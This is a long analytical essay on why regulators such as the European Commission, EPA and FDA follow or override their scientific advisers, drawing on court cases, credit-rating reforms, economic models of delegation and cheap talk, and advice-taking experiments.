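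Hungary challenged the potato's authorisation, and the General Court annulled it in 2013 because the Commission had not returned its revised draft to the national committees for a vote. Chatzopoulou, Leiva Eriksson and Eriksson (2020), in *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority*, conclude that national politics had defeated EFSA's science. That seems too strong, because the court objected to the missing vote, and the Commission could have authorised the potato again if the governments had deadlocked a second time.

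The default rule for deadlocked votes can decide the outcome. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 EU governments opposed a proposal to let farmers grow 1507, an insect-resistant maize, but they fell short of a qualified majority, so the rules left the Commission free to authorise it. If deadlocked applications failed instead, the same votes would have blocked the maize. Under this system, a high rate of agreement between final decisions and EFSA's opinions is weak evidence that governments trust EFSA, since most of them may be voting against its opinions or abstaining.

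The Commission was also unhappy with the arrangement. Its incoming president, Jean-Claude Juncker, told the European Parliament in July 2014 that the Commission should not be able to take such decisions when most governments had not encouraged it to. In 2015 the EU let countries opt out of growing authorised GM crops, and the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for food and feed. Paskalev objects that an opt-out does not fix the central problem, which is that nobody with political responsibility reviews EFSA's judgement before the authorisation.

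### Comparing medicines with food

The 100% figure for GM products leaves out applications on which the Commission made no decision. Paskalev notes that the Commission often sent files back to EFSA and then did not decide on them, and that the courts ruled some of these long delays illegal. Five years later, Chatzopoulou and colleagues wrote that there was still, in practice, a moratorium on new GM crops for cultivation. They think the Commission might have approved several more products if it had considered only EFSA's assessments.

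If EFSA gives 100 favourable opinions, and the Commission authorises 70 of the products and leaves the other 30 files open, a researcher who counts only decisions will find 100% agreement, while one who counts all the opinions will find 70%. The FDA studies have the same problem, since how strict the agency appeared depended on how long researchers waited for it to act. The problem is worse for GM crops because the Commission may never act, and a company can wait years before a court rules on the delay.

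There is no count of how often the Commission follows the EMA's opinions on medicines that is comparable to the FDA's. *Fragmented Transparency* (de Boer, Morvillo and Röttger-Wirtz, 2023) describes the Commission's "heavy reliance" on the opinions of its expert agencies but does not measure it. The Commission seems to depart outright from the EMA's opinions only rarely, and Article 10's short deadlines leave less room for the indefinite delays that GM crops have met. The Commission may therefore agree with the EMA and EFSA at similar rates in completed decisions, but a favourable opinion from the EMA is a much better guide to what will reach the market than one from EFSA.

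Chatzopoulou and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to when governments get involved. The EMA's scientific committees include members from every EU country, so national disagreements can surface while a committee is still writing its opinion. EFSA does not guarantee each country a place on its expert panels, and governments first meet as a group to consider a product after EFSA has finished. By then, a government that dislikes the opinion can only vote against it. Public attitudes also matter, because people who accept genetic engineering in medicine often object to it in food.

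They wrongly state that medicines have no committee stage, when Article 10 provides for one. The difference is probably that governments rarely have reason to use it.

The Commission can also get involved earlier with medicines. An undated European Commission overview describes Commission staff attending EMA committee meetings, where they answer legal questions and raise scientific ones only if the science is too unclear for a decision. If officials can clear up their doubts before the committee adopts its opinion, the Commission will agree with more of the committee's opinions, even without deferring to it.

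### Opinions written into other rules

A credit rating is also an opinion: a private firm such as Moody's grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors can ignore the grade. But in the 1930s, US regulators began writing ratings into their rules. Bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. US law has similarly tied insurance coverage of vaccines to a federal committee's recommendations.

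Under such a rule, no official decides case by case whether to follow the opinion. If the firm downgrades a bond, the bank or broker must by law treat it differently. Regulators rely completely on the rating unless they rewrite the rule, even if they think the rating is wrong. The danger became clear in 2007 and 2008, when rating firms downgraded thousands of mortgage securities, many of which they had given their highest rating. Those firms earned most of their income from the companies whose securities they rated.

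Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. Every federal agency had one year to review its regulations on the creditworthiness of securities, and then had to remove any reference to ratings, or requirement to rely on them, and substitute its own standard. In 2012 the regulator of national banks replaced its ratings test, requiring banks to establish for themselves that an issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers in 2013 and from its main rule for money market funds in 2015. It was still removing them from a rule on securities offerings in 2023.

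Federal regulations clearly came to rely less on ratings automatically, but it is much less clear that banks and officials stopped depending on them. The banking regulator's guidance still treated external ratings as useful information, as long as banks added their own analysis. State insurance regulators, whom the section does not cover, went on using ratings to set how much capital insurers need. In 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, limited an emergency bond-buying programme largely to companies that had held an investment-grade rating on 22 March. The programme could use ratings because it was not the kind of regulation that Congress had told agencies to revise.

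A bank can satisfy the new standard by looking up the rating and recording the same conclusion as its own. Its purchases would look the same as those of a bank that had studied every issuer, and banks rarely publish the first assessments that would show the difference. The reform also moved the judgement from rating firms, which had a conflict of interest, to banks, which have one too because they may profit from the investments they assess.

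### When the advice itself is flawed

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paint, paper, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French government agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed cause of cancer when inhaled. The Risk Assessment Committee of the European Chemicals Agency chose a weaker label, "suspected" carcinogen, for powders containing enough very fine particles. *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), a judgment of the General Court of the European Union, records that the committee adopted its opinion by consensus and that the Commission acted "on the basis of" it. Manufacturers, suppliers and users of the pigment challenged the classification in court.

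The opinion depended heavily on one experiment, the Heinrich study, in which animals that inhaled the dust developed lung tumours. If the lungs held too much dust to clear it, the overload itself might have caused the tumours, and the result would reveal little about titanium dioxide. The committee therefore estimated the volume of dust in the lungs:

volume = mass / density

The committee used the standard density of single particles. But titanium dioxide particles clump together, and the gaps in a clump make it less dense than the particles themselves. If the clumps are half as dense, the same mass of dust takes up twice the volume. The committee might therefore have underestimated the overload and accepted a study it should have set aside.

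In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide, holding that the Commission had made a manifest error in accepting the study. The Commission had not made the calculation itself, but according to the law firm Altius in *Titanium dioxide* (2025), the court reasoned that it "had committed the same error" by relying on the committee's opinion. Officials could not defend the decision by citing the unanimous agreement of qualified scientists.

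France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Before the court ruled, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta gave it an advisory opinion recommending that it overturn the annulment. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, quotes her view that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta conceded that the committee had not clearly explained its choice of density, but argued that a poor explanation did not prove that the committee had ignored the clumping.

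The Court of Justice of the European Union announced on 1 August 2025, in *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (2025), that it had dismissed the appeals, against Ćapeta's advice. It agreed with her that the lower court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the density was appropriate, but it upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account. According to Kila, the judges found nothing in the committee's opinion to show that it had properly considered clumping before choosing the standard value. A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025), confirmed in December that the classification no longer applied.

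Kila, whose firm advises companies, welcomes the ruling as a check on regulators who use scientific uncertainty as an excuse. Altius also approves, but points out that a court can seldom identify an error without considering what the right answer would look like. To fault the committee for not dealing with clumping, the judges first had to accept that it mattered to the calculation, which is itself a modest scientific judgement. They did not rule that the dust is harmless, and their reasoning does not appear to prevent a new classification if the committee deals with the density properly. The EU's ban on titanium dioxide as a food additive is a separate measure. *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification*, by the German risk institute BfR, dates that ban to August 2022.

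Court review of this kind gives officials a reason to read an opinion critically before adopting it. The Commission could check whether the committee had answered the best-known objection to its main study by having someone compare the opinion with the objections, without needing its own toxicologists. That takes far less work than a second assessment and could still catch some serious mistakes.

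The pressure is likely to be uneven, though, because advice that is too strict will probably be challenged in court more often than advice that is too lenient. Pigment makers had the money and the legal standing to sue over a warning they thought unjustified. Members of the public find it much harder to challenge EU decisions, because the courts normally require them to show that a measure concerns them directly and individually.

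### Does a duty to explain make advice binding?

In its 2015 review of the GM rules, the Commission claimed that it was legally obliged to follow EFSA. Paskalev reconstructs the best argument for this. The *Pfizer* ruling seems to let a decision-maker depart from its adviser's opinion only if it has scientific evidence as good as the adviser's. EFSA's mandate is to gather all the relevant evidence before it gives an opinion. If EFSA does its job, the Commission can never have evidence that EFSA has not already weighed, and so can never depart from its opinion.

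If the Commission could never refuse EFSA's advice, EFSA would be taking the decisions, which would create a legal problem. Since a 1958 case called *Meroni*, the EU's courts have restricted EU institutions' power to delegate discretion to bodies that the treaties did not create, although a later ruling on financial regulation loosened the restriction. This doctrine allows EFSA to give advice that the Commission can refuse, but it is doubtful that it allows EFSA to take the decisions itself.

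Paskalev seems right to reject the argument, which depends on reading *Pfizer* as a demand for new evidence. The Council won that case while relying mainly on material its committee had analysed, and the court asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error. The GM food law also requires the Commission to consider "other legitimate factors", such as effects on farming and consumers, and EFSA does not assess those.

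A veterinary committee recommended allowing residues of the hormone progesterone in food, and a lower court held the EU liable because the Commission had failed to act. According to a summary on the legal database Lexploria, the Court of Justice faulted that judgment in 2005 because the lower court had not explained why the Commission had to follow the committee when other sources disagreed.

EFSA accepted the scientific basis for several health claims about glucose that the company Dextro Energy wanted to print on its products. The Commission refused the claims in 2015 because they would encourage people to eat sugar, against the advice of health authorities. It did not dispute EFSA's science, and the EU's courts upheld the refusal.

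| Subject | What the advisers concluded | What the decision-maker did | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginiamycin in feed | The data did not justify a ban | Banned it | Upheld, 2002 |
| Fine particles in air | Lower the limit to 13–14 | Kept it at 15 | Sent back, 2009 |
| Ozone in air | Set the limit at 0.060–0.070 | Set it at 0.075 | Health limit upheld, 2013 |
| Health claims for glucose | The science supported the claims | Refused them | Upheld, 2017 |
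| Titanium dioxide powder | Classify as a suspected carcinogen | Classified it | Annulled, 2022 and 2025 |

Three of the four overrides survived, and the decision that followed the advice did not. That is enough to refute the claim that a duty to explain makes advice legally binding. These are prominent cases rather than a representative sample, so the proportion of wins can't be generalized.

Advice could still be binding in practice if the duty discouraged officials from departing from it. The Commission's record on GM crops fits that explanation, but it fits others equally well, including the default after a deadlock and the comfort of sharing the blame with EFSA. Weimer and Pisani (2016) add another possibility in *Expertise as Justification*. They find that EU officials still justify risk decisions almost entirely in scientific terms, although the *Pfizer* court held that scientific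 legitimacy is not enough to justify the use of public power. Officials who allow themselves only scientific reasons will find it very hard to disagree with their own scientific agency. Refusing the glucose claims was easier because the Commission argued from nutrition policy.

The EPA's record suggests that staff matter too. It departed from its advisers twice in two years despite its duty to explain, but at the time it employed its own scientists, who could write the explanation. The Commission leaves the detailed assessment of medicines and GM foods to its agencies, so when it disagrees it has few people who can make a scientific case. The same duty may therefore make departing from advice slightly harder for a regulator with its own experts but almost impossible for one without them. The two institutions differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot settle this. Researchers could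 test the idea by checking whether regulators that lose scientific staff depart from advice less often, even if the law stays the same.

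## Why decision-makers defer, and what keeps them deferring

The European Commission and the EPA are both legally free to reject scientific advice, but that freedom is of little use to a body that can't judge the advice itself. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1980s, and their models explain well why a decision-maker starts to defer. Blame and the loss of unused skills, which the models mostly leave out, help explain why one might keep deferring after the adviser gets worse.

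### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. They model a boss who has the right to decide and a subordinate who investigates possible projects and recommends one. A regulator and its adviser fit these roles fairly well. In the model, both can put effort into learning what the options are worth, and each ends up knowing either everything or nothing. An informed regulator picks the best option, whatever the adviser recommended. An uninformed one accepts the recommendation, because some of the options are disastrous and a blind choice would be worse, so the adviser has real authority without formal authority.

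Aghion and Tirole also work out how hard the regulator should look. Let V be the value to the regulator of its best option, e the chance that the adviser is informed, and a the fraction of V that the regulator gets, on average, from the adviser's favourite option. A regulator that knows nothing can expect a × e × V from following the advice, so finding out for itself is worth

gain = V × (1 − a × e)

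If the adviser is informed nine times in ten and its favourite option is worth 90% as much to the regulator as the regulator's own, the regulator gains 19% of V by investigating. If the adviser's favourite is worth only half as much, the gain is 55% of V, nearly three times as large. A regulator therefore has the least reason to investigate when its adviser is competent and like-minded.

Workload and deadlines matter too. If the burden of each extra hour of attention grows in proportion to the hours already spent, a regulator with twice as many files will check each of them at most half as thoroughly. Aghion and Tirole show that a shorter deadline leads to a more cursory investigation. They give the example of outside examiners who first see a thesis when they receive it to examine and have little choice but to pass it. The Commission, which has 15 days to draft a decision on a new medicine,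 is in a similar position.

Sharing the right to decide can weaken checking further. If 27 EU governments receive the same opinion from the European Medicines Agency, a government that studies it closely does all of that work itself but shares the benefit with the other 26. Aghion and Tirole find that splitting the benefit this way reduces checking overall, unless the burden of extra effort rises so quickly that many light readers do better than one thorough reader.

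An adviser can also make checking harder by withholding information that would help. In the model, an adviser gains from a well-informed regulator only if the regulator's own choice would suit the adviser well enough. For example, if an adviser is informed 90% of the time and gets 80% of its best outcome when the regulator chooses for itself, it does better by keeping quiet, even though its interests are fairly close to the regulator's.

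Even an uninformed regulator has some leverage, because it can refuse to approve anything until the adviser supplies verifiable evidence that rules out the worst outcome. Aghion and Tirole mention this only in a footnote, but it may be the easiest safeguard for an agency without its own specialists to use.

Checking advice has a drawback that regulators may overlook. In this model, an adviser who expects to be overruled does less work, so a boss can gain by being too busy to interfere. That probably matters less for outside scientists, whose standing among their colleagues gives them a reason to prepare. More checking improves behaviour where everyone knows in advance what counts as cheating, as with tax returns.

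Aghion and Tirole warn against measuring real authority by counting how often a boss overrules a subordinate, because subordinates may not propose what they expect the boss to reject. A boss may also let minor matters pass to build a reputation for intervening only in important ones. An agreement rate can't distinguish either case from one in which the boss agrees because they know too little to judge the proposal.

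### What an adviser with different interests can convey

A regulator that can't investigate has only the adviser's word to go on. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studied an adviser who knows a fact, pays nothing to send a message about it, and wants a somewhat different decision from the one the regulator would choose. They proved that the adviser will, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges the fact falls in. Under some further assumptions, the regulator gains more from the advice when the two parties' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori's 2021 corrigendum corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

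Suppose the risk from a chemical lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the risk, and the adviser wants them stricter by 0.1. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, an adviser who found a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator would learn to discount the figures, the adviser would inflate them further, and they would become meaningless.

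The regulator can still believe two rough messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and responds to each by setting restrictions at the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who finds a risk of exactly 0.3 would like restrictions of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, and so has no reason to prefer either message. An adviser who finds a lower risk does best with the first message and one who finds a higher risk does best with the second, so no adviser gains by lying.

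Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general solution from this condition at the borders between ranges. If g is the gap between what the two sides want, each range is longer than the one before by 4g. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the theory as a yardstick for the honesty of language models, gives the limit on the number of ranges. N ranges are possible only if

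2 × g × N × (N − 1) < 1

The last column of the table follows from these two rules. It compares the regulator's expected squared error with and without advice.

| Gap between adviser and regulator (g) | Most ranges the adviser can convey | Share of the regulator's squared error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

A regulator can therefore benefit from acting on advice that it knows is biased. The adviser in the example can say only two things, yet its advice removes almost two-thirds of the error. The range of risks that each message covers also gets wider in the direction of the bias. A cautious adviser's reassurance covers risks from 0 to 0.3, while its warning covers risks from 0.3 to 1 and is therefore less precise. A regulator with time for only one follow-up question should ask it after a warning.

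These are the best cases. There is always another equilibrium, in which the regulator ignores the adviser and the adviser has no reason to say anything useful. But *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports that advisers in laboratory experiments persistently reveal more than the theory predicts. In the paper's own experiment, most truthful messages were also the adviser's best move, given what the adviser expected the other side to do. Expert committees fit the theory even less well, because they discuss trial data that the regulator can look up.

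### When checking pays

An official deciding whether to check a particular opinion needs a simpler rule. Let p now stand for the adviser's error rate, d for the share of errors that a check would catch, L for the loss from an uncaught error, and c for the cost of a check. Checking pays only if

p × d × L > c

Suppose that 5% of opinions are wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, an uncaught error costs 100 and a check costs 2. The expected saving from a check, p × d × L, is then 3, which is more than the check costs. Over 100 opinions, the regulator spends 200 and catches three of the five errors, saving 300. If the cost of a check rises to 4, perhaps because a company won't release its raw data, the regulator spends 400 to save 300. If the cost stays at 2 but checkers catch only 30% of errors, it spends 200 to save 150. In both cases it does better to follow the advice unchecked.

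A better adviser can lead to more uncaught errors. If the error rate falls from 5% to 3%, the value of a check drops to 1.8, which is too little to justify it. The regulator stops checking, and three errors in every 100 opinions get through, up from two. The regulator is still better off overall because it no longer spends resources on checks, but patients harmed by the extra error may not consider this an improvement.

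That difference matters because the agency pays for the checks from its own budget, while other people bear most of the loss. If officials count the public's loss at only half its value, the check in the first example is worth 1.5 to them, so they skip it even though it would benefit the public.

Checks also raise false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly faults 2% of sound opinions, the regulator acts on every alarm, and rejecting sound advice also costs 100. Because sound opinions are far more common than bad ones, false alarms cost an average of 1.9 per opinion. This reduces the value of a check from 3 to 1.1, which is less than the check costs.

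A sensible agency would check selectively. Suppose one opinion in five comes from a divided panel and is wrong 15% of the time, while the rest are wrong 2.5% of the time. The average error rate is still 5%. If checks raise no false alarms, a check that costs 4 is worth 9 on a divided panel's opinion and 1.5 on the others. The FDA departs from its committees more often after close votes, which is consistent with selective checking, although weak evidence could also explain it.

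All this assumes that officials know the adviser's error rate. In practice they have to estimate it from the errors that come to light. If 10% of opinions are wrong but only one error in ten comes to light, an agency reviewing 100 past opinions will find one mistake and put the error rate at 1%. In the first example, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 3.3%. The agency will therefore decide not to check when it should, and since checks are one of the main ways errors come to light, it will be slow to discover that its estimate is too low.

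### Who gets the blame

An official who finds a problem still has to decide whether to act on it. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, given everything the official knows. Following bad advice costs L. Overriding good advice costs L′, the harm from the wrong decision, plus B, the blame that falls on someone who rejected the experts and turned out to be mistaken. Following therefore has an expected cost of q × L and overriding one of (1 − q) × (L′ + B), so an override pays only if

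q > (L′ + B) / (L + L′ + B)

When L and L′ are both 1 and blame (B) is 0, the threshold is 0.5, and the official goes with whichever side is more likely to be right. Raising B to 3 raises the threshold to 0.8. An official who is 70% sure that the advice is wrong will then follow it, even though overriding it would be better for the public.

Blame can also make checking pointless. In the example with false alarms, 3% of all opinions are errors that the check catches and 1.9% are sound opinions that it wrongly faults. After an alarm, the chance that the advice is wrong is 3 / 4.9, or 61%. That is enough to justify an override when there is no blame, but not when blame raises the threshold to 80%. The official would then follow the advice whatever the check found, so there is no reason to check.

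The threshold depends on the difference in blame between following bad advice and rejecting good advice. If the blame were equal, the threshold would return to 0.5. Officials usually escape much of the blame for following bad advice because they can point to the experts. The titanium dioxide judgments removed some of this protection by holding the Commission responsible for its committee's mistake.

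Two FDA decisions show that an agency can risk criticism whether it overrides its advisers or follows them. Forrest and colleagues recall that after the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, against its committee's recommendation, a congressional inquiry called the review process "atypical" and found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with the company. Five years earlier, the FDA had approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, despite a negative committee vote, while patient groups campaigned hard for approval. Following the committee might have brought the agency more trouble than overriding it, although the official who made the decision gave a different reason, that a refusal could threaten the company's finances.

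There is little systematic evidence on how much blame affects such choices. Most of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed looked mainly at how quickly the FDA approved drugs, which reveals little about whether fear of criticism changed the decision. One of them, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, found that the agency moved faster when a disease had wealthy advocacy groups and more media coverage. Carpenter's interpretation is that delay becomes more politically damaging in these cases, and that the agency weighs this against the danger to its reputation if it approves a bad drug. That suggests officials respond to blame, but an experiment that varied the blame and held the evidence constant would be much more convincing.

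### People discount advice, but institutions may not

Laboratory research on individuals seems at first to contradict all this. In the standard design, which psychologists call the judge-adviser system, a participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

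A participant who first guesses 1,000, receives advice of 2,000 and settles on 1,400 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets on 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. If two people are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, splitting the difference usually gives the best answer, so in that case 0.39 is too low. The usual explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. The true figure may be even lower, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished.

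The average combines different strategies for using advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often moved part of the way towards the advice. Full adoption was fairly rare, and in some studies people rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised.

People give advice more weight when they decide in conditions closer to a regulator's. In the meta-analysis, participants gave advice a weight of 0.48 when the adviser seemed good and 0.32 when the adviser seemed poor. The weight depended on how good the adviser seemed, not on how accurate the advice was. When participants knew nothing special about the adviser, they gave advice a weight of 0.55 on uncertain or subjective questions and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer.

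People may also defer more when the stakes are higher. A typical experiment asks students to guess the dates of historical events for a few dollars. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, studied a Norwegian television show in which contestants estimate things like how far a cow walks in 24 hours and can win up to about $10,000. The 49 contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58. They chose when to ask for it and tended to ask when more money was at stake, but the advice didn't improve their estimates much. Television contestants are an unusual group, and they weren't randomly assigned to high or low stakes. But in an experiment that Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe, family doctors gave a similar weight, 0.54, to an algorithm's estimate of the chance that hypothetical patients had cancer.

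Institutions also differ from individuals in ways that these experiments don't capture. Every participant starts with an estimate and tends to stick to it, but an agency that has delegated the assessment may not have an estimate of its own. The agency has also usually asked for the opinion, whereas fewer than 5% of the results in the meta-analysis came from studies in which taking advice was optional. And a regulator can rarely settle on a position between its own and the adviser's, as a participant can with a number. It has to approve the drug or refuse it, although it can sometimes compromise on the label.

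Rejecting advice takes more work inside an organisation than in an experiment, where a participant can just re-enter their first estimate. An official may have to write down the reasons and persuade lawyers and superiors. If three people must approve an override, and each independently agrees half the time, only one proposed override in eight goes ahead.

A committee also deserves more weight than a single adviser. Løhre and Halkjelsvik point out that if four independent people are each as accurate as the judge, the judge should give their average a weight of 0.8. By the same reasoning, a committee of 12 should get 12/13, or about 0.92. In experiments, people give group advice much less weight than that, so a regulator that follows its committee almost every time may be using the advice better than most people would. The calculation gives the committee too much weight to the extent that its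 members share the same training or have talked one another into the same view, because twelve people who make the same mistake are little more accurate than one.

### Losing the ability to check

In the model of checking, the regulator's skill is fixed, but reviewers who never have to find an adviser's mistakes probably get worse at finding them. When experienced reviewers retire, an agency that hasn't needed their work for years will find it hard to justify replacing them.

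In the earlier example, the adviser's error rate has fallen to 3%, just below the 3.3% above which checking is worthwhile, and the agency has stopped checking. After some years, its staff would catch 30% of errors instead of 60%, and a check would cost 4 instead of 2 because the agency would have to hire outsiders. Checking would then be worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 13.3%. Even if the agency noticed that the adviser's error rate had quadrupled to 12%, it would have no reason to resume checking, although checking would originally have been worthwhile at that rate.

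The numbers are invented, and how quickly a regulator loses such skills is an open question. Some agencies may lose these skills slowly because their scientists do similar work on other products.

An agency can also lose capacity for reasons unrelated to deference. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the FDA was still short of staff in November 2026, after layoffs and early-retirement offers in 2025 led to a mass departure. It was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions, and a lawyer who advises companies on FDA matters thought the shortage was unlikely to end soon. The nominee for commissioner had not yet been confirmed.

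One study that Forrest and colleagues reviewed, covering 1977 to 2000, found that FDA approval times were 3.3 months shorter for each additional 100 staff. An agency that loses reviewers can take longer over each application or review it less closely, and companies and patients complain mainly about delays.

A shortage of reviewers need not make the FDA more dependent on its advisory committees, because it now consults them on so few drugs. It could instead rely more on the analyses that companies submit. Despite the vacancies, at least some reviewers could still recommend refusing a drug and explain why, as they did with Tudriqev in July 2026.

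### Five predictions

The models and the evidence suggest that deference should last longer under five conditions, other things being equal. Researchers could test these predictions if they knew what officials thought before they received the advice, or at least whether anyone on the staff had formed a view.

1. **Checking is costly.** Officials should defer more when a check means repeating an experiment than when it means rereading a calculation. If a new rule gives a regulator access to the raw data, its staff should start to disagree with the advisers more often in writing. If they don't, cost was probably not the obstacle.

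2. **Errors rarely surface.** A regulator that learns within a year whether advice was right should react sooner to a declining adviser than one that has to wait a decade. Advice to refuse a product should be especially safe from correction, except when the company comes back with another trial.

3. **Overriders carry the blame.** Overrides should become more common if officials must also justify following advice, or if a court holds them responsible for an adviser's mistakes. Patient campaigns should have the same effect after a negative vote and the opposite effect after a positive one.

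4. **The law attaches consequences to the advice.** Agreement should fall when legislators remove a duty to explain or take an outside opinion out of a rule. The fall should be small where the decision-maker has no other source of judgement, as may have happened with some banks after the credit rating reforms.

5. **In-house skill shrinks.** Regulators that lose scientific staff should override less, and should take years to recover after they start hiring again. The FDA's recent record does not fit this well. BioSpace reported that the agency went against its committees' votes more in 2025, the year of the mass departure, than it had before. It held very few meetings that year, so the evidence is weak, but it raises the possibility that political appointees who feel no need to match the advisers' science can override them without any staff at all.

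## How deference ends

A decision-maker who no longer wants to follow an adviser can override the advice, stop asking for it or replace the people who give it. US health officials have done all three since 2021. All three can lead to the same decision, but an override is far more visible to outsiders.

### Overriding the advice

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. In fuller data, the highest dose appeared to slow patients' decline in one trial but showed no benefit in the other. On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its neurology committee whether the favourable trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.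 The FDA and Biogen had written the committee's main briefing document together, so any bias in it was likely to favour approval.

The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 without directly contradicting that vote. It used accelerated approval, reasoning that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, and gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm that it did. The committee had not voted on this reasoning. Three committee members resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote the counts of FDA committee votes and called the approval probably the worst in recent US history.

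The FDA's override of its committee on aducanumab had less effect than the approval suggested. In July 2021 the agency narrowed the drug's label from Alzheimer's disease in general to its mild stages. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people received the drug. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, which could have shown whether the committee or the agency was right.

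The FDA soon went back to following the same committee. The members voted 6 to 0 for the next Alzheimer's antibody, lecanemab, in June 2023, and 11 to 0 for donanemab a year later. The agency gave each drug full approval within a month of the vote. Both had more convincing trials than aducanumab, so these matches are weak evidence of reliance, but they suggest that an agency can override a committee once and still rely on it afterward.

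British ministers rejected their advisers' conclusion more openly over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which many young people inhale. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires ministers to consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they bring a drug under the Act, but they need not follow its advice. In March 2023 the council recommended against bringing nitrous oxide under the Act. It thought the harms too small to justify such control, worried about the burden on legitimate users, and wanted better enforcement of an existing ban on selling the gas for its effects. Later that month the government announced that it would control the gas anyway. Since 8 November 2023, possessing it to get high has been a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

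Ministers said they were entitled to take a broader view than the council, and cited antisocial behaviour as well as harm to users. As with the EPA's ozone limit, they had a stronger case for deciding how much harm to tolerate than they would have had for disputing the advisers' science, including whether a ban would reduce the harm. As with the FDA, the override applied to one decision, and in March 2024 the government followed the council's advice to ban a group of synthetic opioids called nitazenes.

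The FDA's 2025 record suggests that it may be deferring less to its advisory committees in general. According to a count by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by BioSpace, the agency went against its committees in three of seven cases that year (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Besides Zusduri and SI-6603, the third case was GSK's blood cancer drug Blenrep, which the FDA approved after a negative vote.

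At the old rate, one would expect about one departure in seven votes. If each decision were independent and the rate had stayed at 16%, the chance of three or more would be one minus the chances of none, one and two:

P = 1 − 0.84⁷ − (7 × 0.16 × 0.84⁶) − (21 × 0.16² × 0.84⁵) ≈ 1 − 0.295 − 0.393 − 0.225 ≈ 0.09

An agency that had not changed would therefore have a year like 2025 about 9% of the time. The chance is 18% if we use the 22% departure rate that Zhang and colleagues found for 2008 to 2015. Three departures out of seven is statistically compatible with an underlying rate between about 10% and 82%. Analysts also tend to write about years that look unusual, so a chance result is more likely to attract attention.

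The three cases also differed in ways that a simple count hides. The committee voted 5 to 3 against one Blenrep combination and 7 to 1 against another. The FDA approved only the first, for patients who had already tried at least two other treatments, so it may have taken some of the advice. The quality of the advice may also have declined. An agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer meeting in May 2025, at which the committee discussed four applications. If that meeting was as chaotic as the insider described, officials had some reason to give its votes less weight.

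### No longer asking

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he told an audience of product developers, adding that the reviews were redundant and created a lot of work for companies and the agency. He appeared to back away from this in a later interview, and resigned in November amid an inquiry into his personal conduct. Jefferies nonetheless took the remarks as a decision to phase the meetings out.

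No FDA advisory committee met on a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. The last committee to meet before the gap voted 10 to 1 against extending Rexulti, an antipsychotic, to post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA followed its advice, refusing the application in September 2025.

It is hard to tell how far this was a deliberate choice. McKenzie, an editor at BioSpace, and a colleague collected several explanations. Kristina Capiak, a management consultant, pointed to staff shortages, stricter limits on members with industry ties, and turnover at the top. The drug centre was on its fifth head in 16 months. Paul Romness, who runs a drug company, thought that faster internal reviews often reach a firm answer long before the agency can organise a public meeting. An agency could therefore stop seeking advice just because nobody had time to arrange it. The agency's vaccine advisers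 did meet twice during the gap, but only to choose the strains for the coming seasons' vaccines.

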